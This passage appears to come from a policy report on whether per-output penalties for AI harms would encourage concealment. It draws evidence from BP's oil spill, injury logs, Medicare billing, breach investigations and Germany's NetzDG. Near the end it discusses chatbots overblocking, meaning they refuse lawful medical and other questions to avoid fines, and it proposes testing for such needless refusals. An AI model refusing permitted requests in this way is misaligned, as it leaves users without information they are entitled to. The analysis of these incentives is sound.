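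BP and the government then disputed how many barrels had spilled. Excluding the oil BP had captured at the well, the government argued for about 4.2 million and BP for about 2.45 million, a difference worth about $7.5 billion at the higher rate. In January 2015 Judge Carl Barbier ruled that the figure was 3.19 million. He had already found BP grossly negligent, so the maximum penalty was about $13.7 billion. Later that year BP agreed to a civil penalty of $5.5 billion.

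While the oil was still flowing, BP told Congress that the best estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels a day. It later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress and admitted that it had withheld much higher estimates by its own engineers. At 5,000 barrels a day, the 87-day spill would have totaled 435,000 barrels. The penalty at the strict liability rate would have been less than $480 million for that amount, compared with about $3.5 billion for the judge's figure.

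The per-barrel charge gave BP a reason to conceal the size of the spill, but BP had other reasons too. A larger spill meant more claims from fishermen and hotels, a lower share price and angrier politicians. BP separately paid $525 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that it had misled investors about the flow. The guilty plea is weak evidence of what anyone at the company was thinking, and in 2015 a judge and jury cleared the central figure, a former executive, of related charges. One case can't show whether BP would have been more honest if the penalty had been a single fixed sum.

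The charge also gave BP a good reason to limit the damage. BP captured about 810,000 barrels, which would have raised the maximum penalty by up to $3.5 billion if they had reached the sea. The charge therefore rewarded BP both for capturing more oil and for reporting less of what escaped. It had not made BP careful enough to prevent the blowout, although nobody knows how many other spills the charge has prevented.

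Concealment was also unlikely to succeed in this case, because scientists could estimate the flow from underwater video and the court could hear experts on the pressure in the reservoir. A developer with the only complete logs of a chatbot's answers could more easily dispute the count, unless the law required it to preserve the logs and let someone else examine them.

### The chance of being caught and the size of the fine

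The pollution studies provide more evidence about the chance of being caught than about the size of the fine. The number of inspections varied widely between facilities, so researchers could compare those with many to those with few. But fines were rare, and most laws set the same maximum for everyone.

One exception, concerning care, is an earlier study by Stafford that Shimshack and Ward mention. It found that hazardous-waste violations declined after a rule change raised the maximum penalty, though it counted only violations that the authorities knew about, so better concealment could explain some of the decline. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%, which would make the size of a fine much less important than whether the regulator fines anyone at all. But that estimate relies partly on comparing years with and without a fine, and two dozen fines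 are too few to separate the effect of a fine's size from the effect of there being a fine.

The closest evidence on how much penalties affect disclosure is the apparent effect of state immunity laws. Immunity lowers the penalty for violations that companies report themselves, but not for those that regulators discover. A per-output penalty would raise both penalties. None of these studies observed such an increase while also counting unreported violations. That would require an independent count, for instance from water samples taken downstream of a mill. For a chatbot, a regulator could ask it the same questions before and after the penalty changed, and compare the number of harmful answers with the number the developer reported.

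## Studies of per-injury charges and liability in workplaces, hospitals and computer security

Workplace injuries and hospital infections happen to people who see doctors and can complain, so there is often a record of the harm that the firm doesn't control. Researchers can sometimes use that record to check whether actual harms fell along with reported ones, which was rarely possible in the pollution studies.

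### Injuries at work

American employers pay for most work injuries through workers' compensation insurance, a form of strict liability. The insurance covers an injured worker's medical costs and part of any lost wages, and the worker usually gives up the right to sue in return. Insurers set larger employers' premiums according to their past claims, a practice called experience rating, so the premium works somewhat like a per-output penalty.

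If one injury raises a builder's premium by $8,000 a year for three years, the builder saves $24,000 by preventing it. The builder saves the same amount if the injury happens but the worker doesn't file a claim, perhaps because a foreman discouraged them.

Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007), in *Systematic Review of the Prevention Incentives of Insurance and Regulatory Mechanisms for Occupational Health and Safety*, found moderate evidence that a higher degree of experience rating reduces injuries, and stronger evidence that penalising employers does. But studies of experience rating often measure injuries by counting compensation claims, so some of the apparent reduction may be injuries that went unclaimed.

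Official injury logs can be badly incomplete. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the logs of 38 construction contractors with an independent count of injuries, and surveyed 1,390 employees about how seriously their company took safety. Companies with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in the log, compared with 47% at companies with a good one.

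The less careful companies were also more secretive, or at least kept worse records. If a company of each kind had logged ten injuries, the less careful one would really have had about 53 and the more careful one about 19, but a regulator comparing the logs would see no difference. The study didn't compare companies facing different premiums, so it can't show how much of the under-reporting came from the cost of claims.

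### Infections that Medicare stopped paying for

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, used to pay hospitals extra for treating infections the hospitals had caused. *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, by Bastani, Goh and Bayati, cites an estimate that a hospital's margin on an intensive-care patient could rise more than eightfold if the patient caught an infection there.

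On October 1, 2008, Medicare stopped paying extra for several complications it considered preventable, including bloodstream and urinary tract infections caused by catheters. It still pays extra if the patient arrived with the infection, which usually means that staff detected it within 48 hours of admission. A hospital can therefore avoid the loss by preventing the infection, but also by recording it as present on arrival or leaving it off the bill.

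The policy doesn't seem to have prevented many infections. In *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012) followed 398 hospitals or hospital systems from January 2006 to March 2011. They used the hospitals' reports to a national infection surveillance network instead of their bills. Bloodstream and urinary infections from catheters had both been declining long before the policy began, and so had a type of pneumonia that the policy didn't cover. After adjusting for these trends, the researchers found the same rate of bloodstream infections after the policy as before it, and a 3% higher rate of urinary infections, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

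Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues, in *Impact of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Hospital-Acquired Conditions Policy*, found that hospitals did bill for fewer of both infections immediately after the policy took effect. They warn that this may reflect changes in how hospitals coded their bills. They studied 569 hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York, so the two studies cover different groups of hospitals. Even so, because the surveillance data showed no matching drop, the sudden drop in billed infections looks more like a change in recording than in care.

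Waters, Daniels and colleagues (2015) found some contrary evidence in *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions*. The trends for both infections improved after the policy, while those for pressure ulcers and injuries from falls did not. They suggest that hospitals had proven ways to prevent the infections but not the other two. If so, a charge for harm works better when firms know how to prevent the harm, and it would work less well for AI faults that nobody can reliably fix. But as The Hospitalist (2015) pointed out, the result depends on how accurately each hospital recorded its own cases, and something other than the policy may have caused the improvement.

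Neither study tested a large penalty. In 2009, Peter McNair estimated the policy's total financial effect at about $1.1 million a year nationwide for six conditions. That is a few hundred dollars per hospital, which the infection-control blog post *Does pay for performance in HAI pay off?* (2012) called "about nothing". The post concluded that Medicare might need a larger penalty.

### How Bastani and colleagues inferred misreporting

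Bastani and colleagues suggest another reason for the policy's weak effect, which is that hospitals avoided the penalty by mislabelling infections. They compared states rather than bills from before and after 2008, because the earlier bills didn't distinguish infections caught in hospital from those present on arrival.

By January 2008, 26 states required hospitals to report harmful events to the state. These rules didn't charge hospitals for infections, but they did penalize concealment, since a state could inspect a hospital's records and fine it for deliberate misreporting. Bastani and colleagues classed eight states as strict because they required reports to include at least two of three details: a number identifying the patient's medical or billing record, a full description of the event, and its cause.

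They then examined almost a million Medicare hospital stays from 2009 and 2010. After adjusting for the patients' age, medical history and other characteristics, they found that hospitals in strict states reported about 1.2 fewer infections present on arrival per 1,000 stays. The same hospitals reported about 0.5 more infections caught in hospital.

The argument depends on both differences appearing together. The table shows what each explanation would predict for hospitals in the strict states.

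| Possible difference in strict states | Infections reported as present on arrival | Infections reported as caught in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Better care | No change | Fewer |
| Faster detection on arrival | More | Fewer |
| Patients more prone to infection | More | More |
| Patients less prone to infection | Fewer | Fewer |
| More honest labelling | Fewer | More |
| What the bills showed | Fewer | More |

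More honest labelling best fits the billing records, but hospitals in strict states may instead have been slower to notice infections that patients brought with them, and so wrongly recorded them as acquired in hospital. Bastani and colleagues think this is unlikely. Nurses do much of the work of detecting infections, and three quarters of the strict states had rules on nurse staffing, compared with 8% of the others. Hospitals in strict states also had slightly lower death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. None of this directly measures how quickly they detected infections, so slower detection remains a possible explanation.

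States might also have adopted strict rules because their hospitals had unusually many infections. To account for this, Bastani and colleagues used differences in taxes, government spending and labour regulation to predict which states would have strict rules. The predicted strictness was still associated with more reported hospital infections.

They estimate that hospitals in the other states wrongly recorded at least 10,817 infections a year as present on arrival, out of 58,520 reported that way. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that the strict states had no mislabelling, but it also assumes that the adjustments captured every important difference between the patients.

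Earlier checks of medical records had given conflicting results. A review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found that staff often recorded infections acquired in the hospital as present on arrival, or missed them. The health department's inspector general reviewed a few hundred records from across the country and found little misreporting. Infections are rare enough that samples this small can easily miss or exaggerate the problem.

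Bastani and colleagues estimate that the mislabelled infections cost Medicare $200 million a year. That is hard to reconcile with McNair's estimate, because hospitals can't have saved $200 million by evading a policy that cost them only about $1 million. Most of the $200 million comes from multiplying 1,561 bloodstream infections by $110,800, an estimate of the average extra cost of such an infection. A hospital probably lost much less when Medicare refused to pay for one. Medicare pays a fixed sum for each kind of stay, with more for complications, so if the patient has another serious complication, ignoring the infection often leaves the payment unchanged. The count of bloodstream infections is also very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 100 to 3,000.

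If the financial stakes were this small, many of the errors were probably not deliberate. Bastani and colleagues take no position on intent, and mention that nurses and billing staff may misunderstand each other. Medicare also published hospitals' infection rates, so a hospital could have been protecting its reputation. Even when a mistake is careless, a hospital has little reason to correct it if it makes the hospital look better.

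In October 2014, Medicare added a further penalty for hospitals with high rates of these and other complications. Bastani and colleagues warned that this could increase misreporting and punish the hospitals that reported accurately. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) noted that a hospital with a high reported infection rate may therefore be one of the better ones for patients.

### Breach investigations directed by lawyers

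Companies that suffer a cyberattack face a less definite charge than hospitals do. Customers may sue them for neglecting security, and regulators may investigate, but the cost of any one attack is hard to predict. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this legal risk affects what companies write down.

American law generally keeps confidential legal advice out of court. This protection can extend to a security firm's investigation of an attack if a lawyer hires the firm to help advise the client. Lawyers therefore often direct these investigations. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

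Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They reached lawyers at 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers. One of the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, because early discussions showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or lead them to withdraw. The team sorted the lawyers' answers to 24 questions into categories to count them, and sent a summary of the findings to everyone they had interviewed.

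All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage investigators to write a final report. About half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers had become more cautious after two court decisions in 2020 made them doubt that they could keep such reports confidential. One of them used to obtain written reports in about three quarters of cases, and now did so in at most a quarter.

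When investigators did write a report, lawyers often told them what to leave out:

- **Recommendations.** One lawyer worried that a client would carry out three of nine suggestions and then suffer an attack that one of the others would have stopped.
- **Judgments about the client's security.** One investigator had learned never to comment on it in writing, even if the password was "passw0rd".
- **Weak points.** A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a particular server vulnerable.
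- **Adjectives and adverbs.** One lawyer banned both.

Lawyers were more willing to allow a report if the client had been well protected before the attack. The written record therefore makes companies look better prepared than they were, and contains the least information about the most instructive attacks.

Secrecy also affected the investigations. Many lawyers preferred to hire a security firm that hadn't worked for the client before, because a court was more likely to accept that the firm's work was legal advice. Those investigators had to learn an unfamiliar network during an emergency. Some lawyers asked the employees who best understood the network to leave calls once they had answered a question.

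Investigators thought that these practices made later attacks more likely. A company without written recommendations can't check a year later whether it has followed them, and its technical staff have nothing to show managers when asking for money. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses a client needs to block. Many of the lawyers replied that spoken advice was enough. Some also said that investigators' early theories were often wrong and that their recommendations were partly advertisements for further services.

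Investigators and lawyers both have a financial interest in the answer, because investigators sell reports and lawyers sell help with keeping information confidential. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish exactly how common a practice is or what causes it. They also didn't compare later attacks on companies with and without written reports. The study is strong evidence that fear of lawsuits leads companies to write less down, and weaker evidence that this makes them less secure.

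The effect was smaller before an attack. Most interviewees thought companies would keep testing their defences despite the legal risk, because the benefits were much greater, although a few lawyers feared that some clients would test less. This somewhat eases the worry that penalties discourage firms from searching for faults. However, lawyers did tone down the results. One received a security assessment full of red warnings and told the testers to leave it as a draft. An AI developer's lawyers could likewise allow red-teaming but soften the account of what it found.

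Many of the lawyers' fears came from negligence law, so strict liability would remove some of them. But a fixed charge per output would make the number of harmful outputs much more sensitive information. In the dosage case, lawyers might let engineers write freely about why the chatbot gave the wrong dose, but discourage them from searching the logs to count how many users received it.

### Who else can count the harm

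A second record limits concealment only if somebody compares it with the first. The companies left about half or more of the builders' injuries out of their logs, even though the injuries left enough evidence for researchers to count them. Hospitals keep medical records that could expose a false bill, but Medicare can't afford to have experts read them all.

In the comparison between states, merely having a reporting system was associated with a small improvement in hospitals' reporting that was not statistically significant. The clearest improvement came where hospitals had to give details about the patient. Bastani and colleagues think this is because an inspector can use a record number to find the original file. An AI regulator could likewise require each incident report to identify the conversations involved and check a sample of them against the developer's logs, which would be much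 easier than verifying a bare total.

Cyberattacks are the hardest of these harms for outsiders to count, because many leave no visible trace. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most early cyber insurance covered little besides breaches of personal data, because companies had to report those breaches and insurers had too little data to price other risks.

Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers almost never received written findings from investigators, even though they pay for the damage. One insurance broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides on a call but wouldn't let them take screenshots. Insurers generally accepted this because they would also have to pay if a customer lost a lawsuit, and some feared that customers would leave for a less demanding competitor.

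Without this information, insurers did little to reward care. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry because they couldn't measure how well the company protected itself. A company that improved its security therefore often paid the same premium as before. Under experience rating, an employer's premium does depend on its own record.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. It proposes that insurers require detailed logs and a structured investigation report before paying a large claim. Its lead author works for an AI insurance company, so the proposal would also create business for firms like his own. The harder problem is that AI insurers, like cyber insurers, will pay for lawsuits and compete for customers, so they will have the same reasons not to insist on logs and reports. A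 legal duty to keep the logs would help, because no insurer could then win customers by asking for fewer logs.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose separating a company's investigation of a cyberattack from the evidence used to hold it responsible. A privilege would keep the company's response to the attack out of court, even if the company shared its findings with insurers or regulators, but wouldn't cover security work done before the attack. In exchange, companies would have to report all severe attacks, and software or an independent firm could preserve the technical evidence for regulators and the people suing. The payment card industry already requires a certified investigator to establish the facts after some breaches.

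Under this arrangement, an AI developer's engineers could write a candid account of a fault while somebody else preserved the conversations. Like Colorado's audit privilege, it would protect analysis but not facts. Unlike the privilege, it wouldn't let the company decide which facts to collect.

In medicine, liability has produced useful information. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists started the Closed Claims Project to collect insurers' files on resolved malpractice claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the project with using these files to improve practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to obtain. Other changes, including better monitoring equipment, came in the same period, so the project's contribution is uncertain.

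The project avoided two of the problems in computer security. Patients or their families had made the claims, so, unlike the hospital programmes that disclose errors to patients, it didn't depend on doctors admitting mistakes. The cases were also over, so studying a file was much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Its weakness was that claims can take years to close. That delay matters less in anaesthesia than in AI, where a developer may have replaced the model several times before the first case ends.

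## What takedown laws did to removal and to transparency reports

Social media companies, like AI developers, handle far more text than people could check, so laws that penalise them for leaving unlawful posts online closely resemble a per-output penalty for AI. Germany's law is among the best studied, partly because it made companies publish how many complaints they received and how many posts they removed.

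### How Germany's law worked

The Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, took full effect on January 1, 2018. It created no new crimes. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, explains that it listed 22 existing offences, such as defamation and calls for violence, and made social networks with more than two million users in Germany act on complaints about them. A complaint set off these steps:

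1. The network checked whether the post was unlawful.
2. If the post was manifestly unlawful, the network had 24 hours to delete it or block it in Germany.
3. If the case was less clear, the network usually had seven days.
4. Every six months, any network that received more than 100 complaints a year published a report on them and on what it had done.

Networks didn't have to look for unlawful posts that nobody had complained about.

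The Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, could fine a network only for "systemic failure", its head told parliament in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020* (Friehe, 2020). This meant that the network had organised its handling of complaints so badly that it repeatedly mishandled similar cases. A wrong decision in an individual case could not bring a fine, although people often took the maximum fine of €50 million to be the penalty for failing to delete a single post.

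Campaigners against online abuse supported limiting the fines to systemic failures. In HateAid's *Stellungnahme aus der Zivilgesellschaft zu dem Entwurf zur Überarbeitung der Leitlinien* (2021), a comment on draft guidelines for the fines, they agreed that fining single errors could push networks to delete lawful posts as a precaution. But they complained that the draft didn't make clear when a failure counted as systemic. They also doubted that anyone could prove what a network's internal instructions were, since in one recent case only a whistleblower had brought them to light.

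The NetzDG penalized systemic failure, so it was not a per-output penalty, and even systemic failure was hard to prove. By the end of May 2020 the office had opened about 1,440 proceedings and imposed one fine, for a faulty transparency report. To fine a network for leaving posts online, the office had to establish that each post was criminal, ask a court to confirm this, and show a pattern. Friehe reported that the office had not yet taken a case to that stage. Most of the posts that users sent to the office were doubtful and needed a full legal opinion.

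### France's penalty for each post

France came much closer to a per-output penalty. The Avia law, which parliament adopted in May 2020, would have given large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful hateful or sexual content after a complaint. Each failure would have carried a criminal fine of €250,000, or €1.25 million for a company.

A platform facing that fine would have had little reason to leave a doubtful post online. Suppose a post earns the platform €0.10, and prosecutors pursue one in a hundred failures to remove an unlawful post. The expected fine for each failure is then €12,500, so the platform saves money by removing any post with more than a one-in-125,000 chance of being unlawful.

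The Constitutional Council struck down the duty on June 18, 2020, before it took effect. It gave several reasons:

- Platforms had to judge legality without a court, although some of the offences turn on technical points of law or on context.
- They had only 24 hours, however many complaints arrived and however many of those were unfounded.
- The law didn't make clear when a platform could escape liability.
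- The penalty applied to every failure to remove a post, starting with the first, whether or not the platform had failed before.

The Council concluded that the Avia law was bound to encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, lawful or not. The duty never took effect, so this prediction was never tested, and the evidence on how platforms behaved comes from Germany's milder rule.

### Whether hateful posts declined

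Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared Twitter users in Germany with users in Austria, who write in the same language and faced the same Twitter rules, but not the NetzDG. They sampled 602 users in Germany and 735 elsewhere, mostly in Austria, all followers of one of two right-wing populist parties, the German AfD or the Austrian FPÖ. They collected about 160,000 of these users' tweets on migration and religion, from 18 months before the law took effect to 18 months after. Google's Perspective software scored each tweet from 0 to 1 on six measures of hatefulness.

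Relative to the comparison group, tweets from Germany became slightly less hateful. Most scores fell by about 0.02, or 6% to 10% of a standard deviation. The number of hateful tweets per user fell by roughly a tenth. The average user in the sample posted about nine attacks on people's identity a month, so this meant about one fewer. Tweets on other subjects didn't change.

The law seems to have mainly reduced tweets in the middle of the range of hatefulness. The most hateful tweets were about as common as before, and threats didn't decline significantly either. Andres and Slivko suggest this was because threats were already illegal, but so was everything else on the law's list. Many of the tweets that disappeared or became milder may therefore have been lawful.

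Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, made the comparison within Germany. They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee", and compared users the law should have affected more with users it should have affected less.

| Users compared with others | Fall in the toxicity of their tweets about refugees |
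|---|---|
| The most toxic quarter before the law | 19% |
| Followers of the AfD | 5% |

The 19% figure probably overstates the effect. People who posted unusually toxic tweets in one period will tend to post milder ones in the next even without the law, because for some of them the toxicity was temporary. The comparison with AfD followers largely avoids this problem, and its result is close to that of Andres and Slivko.

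In both studies, the researchers could only download tweets that were still online, so a fall in hatefulness could mean that Twitter removed more hateful tweets, that users wrote fewer, or both.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also looked for effects outside social media by comparing German municipalities where the AfD had many Facebook followers per head with those where it had few. Both groups had followed similar trends before the law. Afterwards, attacks on refugees fell by an extra 1% for each additional standard deviation in followers. The effect was about twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals, which suggests that the law made attacks harder to organise online. Surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees.

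Jiménez Durán and colleagues got a similar result with a second method. They combined figures from 21 other countries to estimate what would have happened in Germany without the law, and concluded that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. This estimate is less reliable, because countries record hate crimes differently and few of the others had just taken in over a million refugees, as Germany had.

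The law seems to have reduced harm a little, even though the office had not fined anyone for leaving posts online. But besides threatening fines, it made networks set up complaint procedures, and they assigned staff to handle the complaints. According to Heldt, Facebook had about 65 people doing this in 2018, YouTube about 100 and Twitter more than 50. A law that required the staff and the procedures, with a much smaller fine, might have reduced harm as much.

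### Whether platforms removed too much

Critics of the NetzDG had expected overblocking of lawful posts. *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), the German government's reply to questions from members of parliament, gives removal rates that look reassuring at first.

| Network | Share removed, first half of 2018 | Share removed, second half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
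| Twitter (complaints) | 11% | 15% |
| YouTube (reported items) | 27% | 23% |
| Facebook (reported items) | 21% | 29% |

The government argued that networks were not accepting complaints without scrutiny, since they left most of the reported posts online. This is good evidence against the fear that they would delete everything reported, but it doesn't show that they deleted the right posts.

Suppose users report 1,000 posts and the network removes 110 of them, about Twitter's rate in 2018. If only 50 of the posts were unlawful, the network removed at least 60 lawful ones, so more than half of its removals were mistakes. If 300 were unlawful, it left at least 190 unlawful posts online. The removal rate is the same in both cases, so somebody has to read the posts to tell which one happened.

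Andres and Slivko note that the official evaluation lacked the data to judge the quality of networks' decisions. In a legal opinion commissioned by the justice ministry, the law professor Martin Eifert wrote that the belief in systematic overblocking remained "mere speculation" without a full review of content. The government then went further, stating in its report that there were no signs of overblocking.

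Marc Liesching, a professor of media law, and several colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in March 2021. They set out legal criteria for overblocking and found indications of it in the existing data. They also found that the NetzDG probably had no significant direct effect, because networks removed far more content under their own rules, often automatically, than under the law alone.

Much of the disagreement concerns the networks' own rules. Networks checked a reported post against these rules first, and considered German criminal law only if the post passed. At YouTube, the share of removals based on the NetzDG fell from 27.7% in the first half of 2018 to 2.5% in the second half of 2020. Over the same period, removals under YouTube's own rules rose from 42,121 to 71,612. In June 2019, YouTube banned Holocaust denial worldwide. Holocaust denial is also a crime in Germany, so part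 of the shift may be posts that YouTube would previously have removed under the NetzDG.

The German federal government pointed out that a network may choose to ban lawful posts, so removing one under house rules isn't automatically overblocking. This is reasonable if the network would have had the same rule anyway. But if it tightened the rule because of the NetzDG, the law caused the removal, and the post probably came down in every country at once. Heldt mentions this concern, but adds that networks might not tighten their rules this way because adapting worldwide rules to one country's law may cost too much. Readers can't tell from removal figures why a network wrote a rule.

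Friehe also reported no sign that networks were deleting posts hastily for fear of fines. But the office wasn't well placed to notice, because users mostly wrote to it to complain that a network had left a post online. Someone whose lawful post had been deleted had less reason to contact an agency that punished networks for deleting too little.

The removal figures make it very unlikely that platforms deleted reported posts wholesale. Platforms may still have overblocked on a smaller scale. The decline in moderately hateful tweets is consistent with that, but users may also have toned down their own posts. A 2021 amendment gave both the person who complained and the person who wrote the post a right to have the decision reviewed.

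### Complaints that didn't count

The transparency reports had a more basic problem, because networks had some control over what counted as a complaint.

| Half-year | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2018 | 886 | 214,827 | 264,818 |
| Second half of 2018 | 500 | 250,957 | 256,462 |
| First half of 2019 | 674 | 304,425 | 496,346 |
| Second half of 2019 | 3,087 | 277,478 | 843,527 |
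| First half of 2020 | 4,292 | 388,824 | 765,715 |
| Second half of 2020 | 4,211 | 323,792 | 811,469 |

Facebook had more users than either of the others, so its users can hardly have seen so much less to complain about. (YouTube counted reported items and the others counted complaints, but this makes little difference to such a large gap.)

Heldt traces the gap to the design of the complaint forms. On YouTube and Twitter, users reporting a post could tick a box to make their report a NetzDG complaint. On Facebook, the report button beside a post offered only the company's own categories, such as hate speech or harassment. To make a NetzDG complaint, users had to find a separate form through a link next to Facebook's legal information. That form warned that false statements could be punishable.

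If someone used the ordinary button to report a post that was criminal under German law, the report therefore didn't appear in the NetzDG figures. Facebook might still remove the post worldwide, since its *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018) explains that the company's worldwide standards often overlap with German law. But the public couldn't learn how many such reports Facebook received, how many it acted on or how quickly.

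Facebook may have chosen this design for reasons other than secrecy, since a company that operates in many countries saves money by applying one set of rules everywhere. Heldt declines to guess at the motive. The design also had a legal advantage. Complaints under the NetzDG came with deadlines and record-keeping duties and had to be included in the next report, but Facebook read the law as not applying these requirements to complaints made through the ordinary button.

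On July 2, 2019, the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for its first report. The office's main charge was that the report counted only complaints made through the hard-to-find form, which were a small part of those Facebook had received. It also criticised the report's account of staff training and of how Facebook informed users of its decisions. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Facebook disputed the charge and planned to appeal "to get the clarity we need", but later intended to drop the appeal. The case was still open in June 2020. Andres and Slivko, citing a German news report, write that Facebook had paid €5 million in fines under the law by September 2021, which presumably includes a further penalty on top of the original €2 million.

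Facebook changed its reporting after the €2 million fine, an amount it earned in about 20 minutes in 2018. The number of complaints it reported rose more than fourfold in the next half-year, while YouTube's fell and Twitter's rose by 70%, but Facebook's count was still under 1% of Twitter's. Facebook also stated for the first time, in its report for the second half of 2020, how many posts it had removed under the NetzDG and how many under its own rules. The publicity or the regulator's instructions may have mattered more than the money. Friehe describes several networks that improved their reports after the office opened proceedings, without being fined.

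The other well-known fines also concerned procedure. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany Fines Telegram For Failing To Comply With Online Content Moderation Law* reports two penalties against Telegram, totaling €5.125 million, for having no proper way to report unlawful content and no legal contact in Germany, failures a regulator can check by opening the app.

Penalties for poor reports can also discourage networks from publishing detail. The law firm Taylor Wessing, which defended networks against the office, wrote that the office based its investigations on small inconsistencies in transparency reports. If so, a network that published more detail gave the office more to investigate. The firm has reason to portray its clients' opponent as petty, but the incentive is plausible. A regulator could weaken it by fining only omissions that change the overall picture.

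Germany changed the definition that Facebook had relied on, with effect from February 2022. The new wording, which HateAid quotes, covered any request to remove a post unless the user was clearly not alleging that the post was unlawful. HateAid argued that the route a user chose for the request should therefore no longer matter, although the draft guidelines still gave it some weight.

The same reform also required networks to pass some reported posts, and data about the people who wrote them, to the federal police. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, challenged this duty in court in 2021, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reported that they didn't have to comply for the time being.

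### Newer laws in Europe and the United States

The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of the NetzDG in 2024. It sets no general deadline in hours for removing unlawful posts, and is meant to discourage platforms both from leaving unlawful posts up and from removing lawful ones. When a platform removes a post, it must give the author its reasons and a way to appeal. All but the smallest platforms must also send those reasons to a public database, so researchers no longer depend only on totals that each company calculates in its own way. The database still lacks most of the removed posts, so researchers can't use it to determine whether the removals were right.

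The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and of up to 1% for giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The European Commission's first fine under the Act was for a lack of transparency, as Germany's had been. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for the misleading design of its "verified" badges, the poor state of its public advertising archive, and the obstacles it placed in the way of researchers who wanted public data. The Commission did not have to decide whether any particular post was lawful. Two months earlier, it had reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult for users to report illegal content, much the same complaint the German office had made in 2019.

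The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, is closer to a per-output penalty. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, after a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission can seek more than $50,000 per violation. If it treats each ignored request as a violation, a platform's total penalty will grow with the number of images it fails to remove.

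The Act gives platforms little reason to hesitate before removing an image. It protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith, and it doesn't require them to offer the person who posted it an appeal. It also doesn't require transparency reports, so the public may struggle to learn how often platforms remove lawful images. This trade-off may be worthwhile for intimate images, since the harm to victims is severe and few lawful posts look similar. The same rules would do more damage if they covered political speech or medical advice.

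### From removed posts to refused questions

Germany avoided the strongest incentive for overblocking by not fining individual mistakes. A per-output penalty would create that incentive for AI developers, who could overblock by having their chatbots refuse lawful requests.

In the dosage case, suppose the company earns two cents from each answer about medicines, owes $1,000 for each harmful answer the authorities detect, and expects them to detect one in five. The expected penalty for a harmful answer is then $200, so the company loses money on any type of question for which more than one answer in 10,000 is harmful. If it can't bring the error rate below that level, it does better to refuse all questions of that type, even if about 9,998 of every 10,000 answers would have been safe.

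Under a takedown law, the company also gets a warning, because liability starts only after somebody complains about a particular post. A per-output penalty can apply to an answer that nobody has questioned yet. Lawmakers could instead fine a developer only for harmful answers that continue after a complaint. This would reduce the pressure to refuse questions, and would suit faults that are quick to correct. But the developer would have less reason to prevent the first wrong answers, and the complaint might come too late for patients who had followed them.

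AI developers can be cautious without making their models refuse. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) suggests using language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. Müller and Schwarz, who also worked on the German hate-crime study, expect this to distort public debate less. A chatbot could similarly explain what a medicine does and send the user to a pharmacist for the dose. The user would still get less information, and a count of refusals wouldn't include that loss.

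Excessive caution should be easier to measure in chatbots than on social media. Once a network deletes a post, outsiders usually can't read it. With a chatbot, testers can ask the same questions before and after a law takes effect, and check for needless refusals and vaguer answers as well as harmful ones. The developer would need to keep older versions available for testing, because otherwise a change in the model could look like a response to the law.

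The German reports also suggest how a developer might keep harms out of its official figures without hiding any individual case. It could treat a user's complaint as product feedback, or as a breach of its own usage policy, and report only complaints made through a separate legal form. A law that defines an incident by what the user describes, regardless of how they submit it, would make this harder. The regulator could then submit test complaints through the ordinary feedback button and check whether they appear in the next report.

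## Programmes that protect people and firms that report

Aviation regulators, hospitals and competition authorities have all tried to get more reports by making it less risky to report. Removing the penalty for reported incidents should increase reports if penalties make people secretive, and should also increase accidents if penalties make people careful.

### Pilots who report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those of other airlines.

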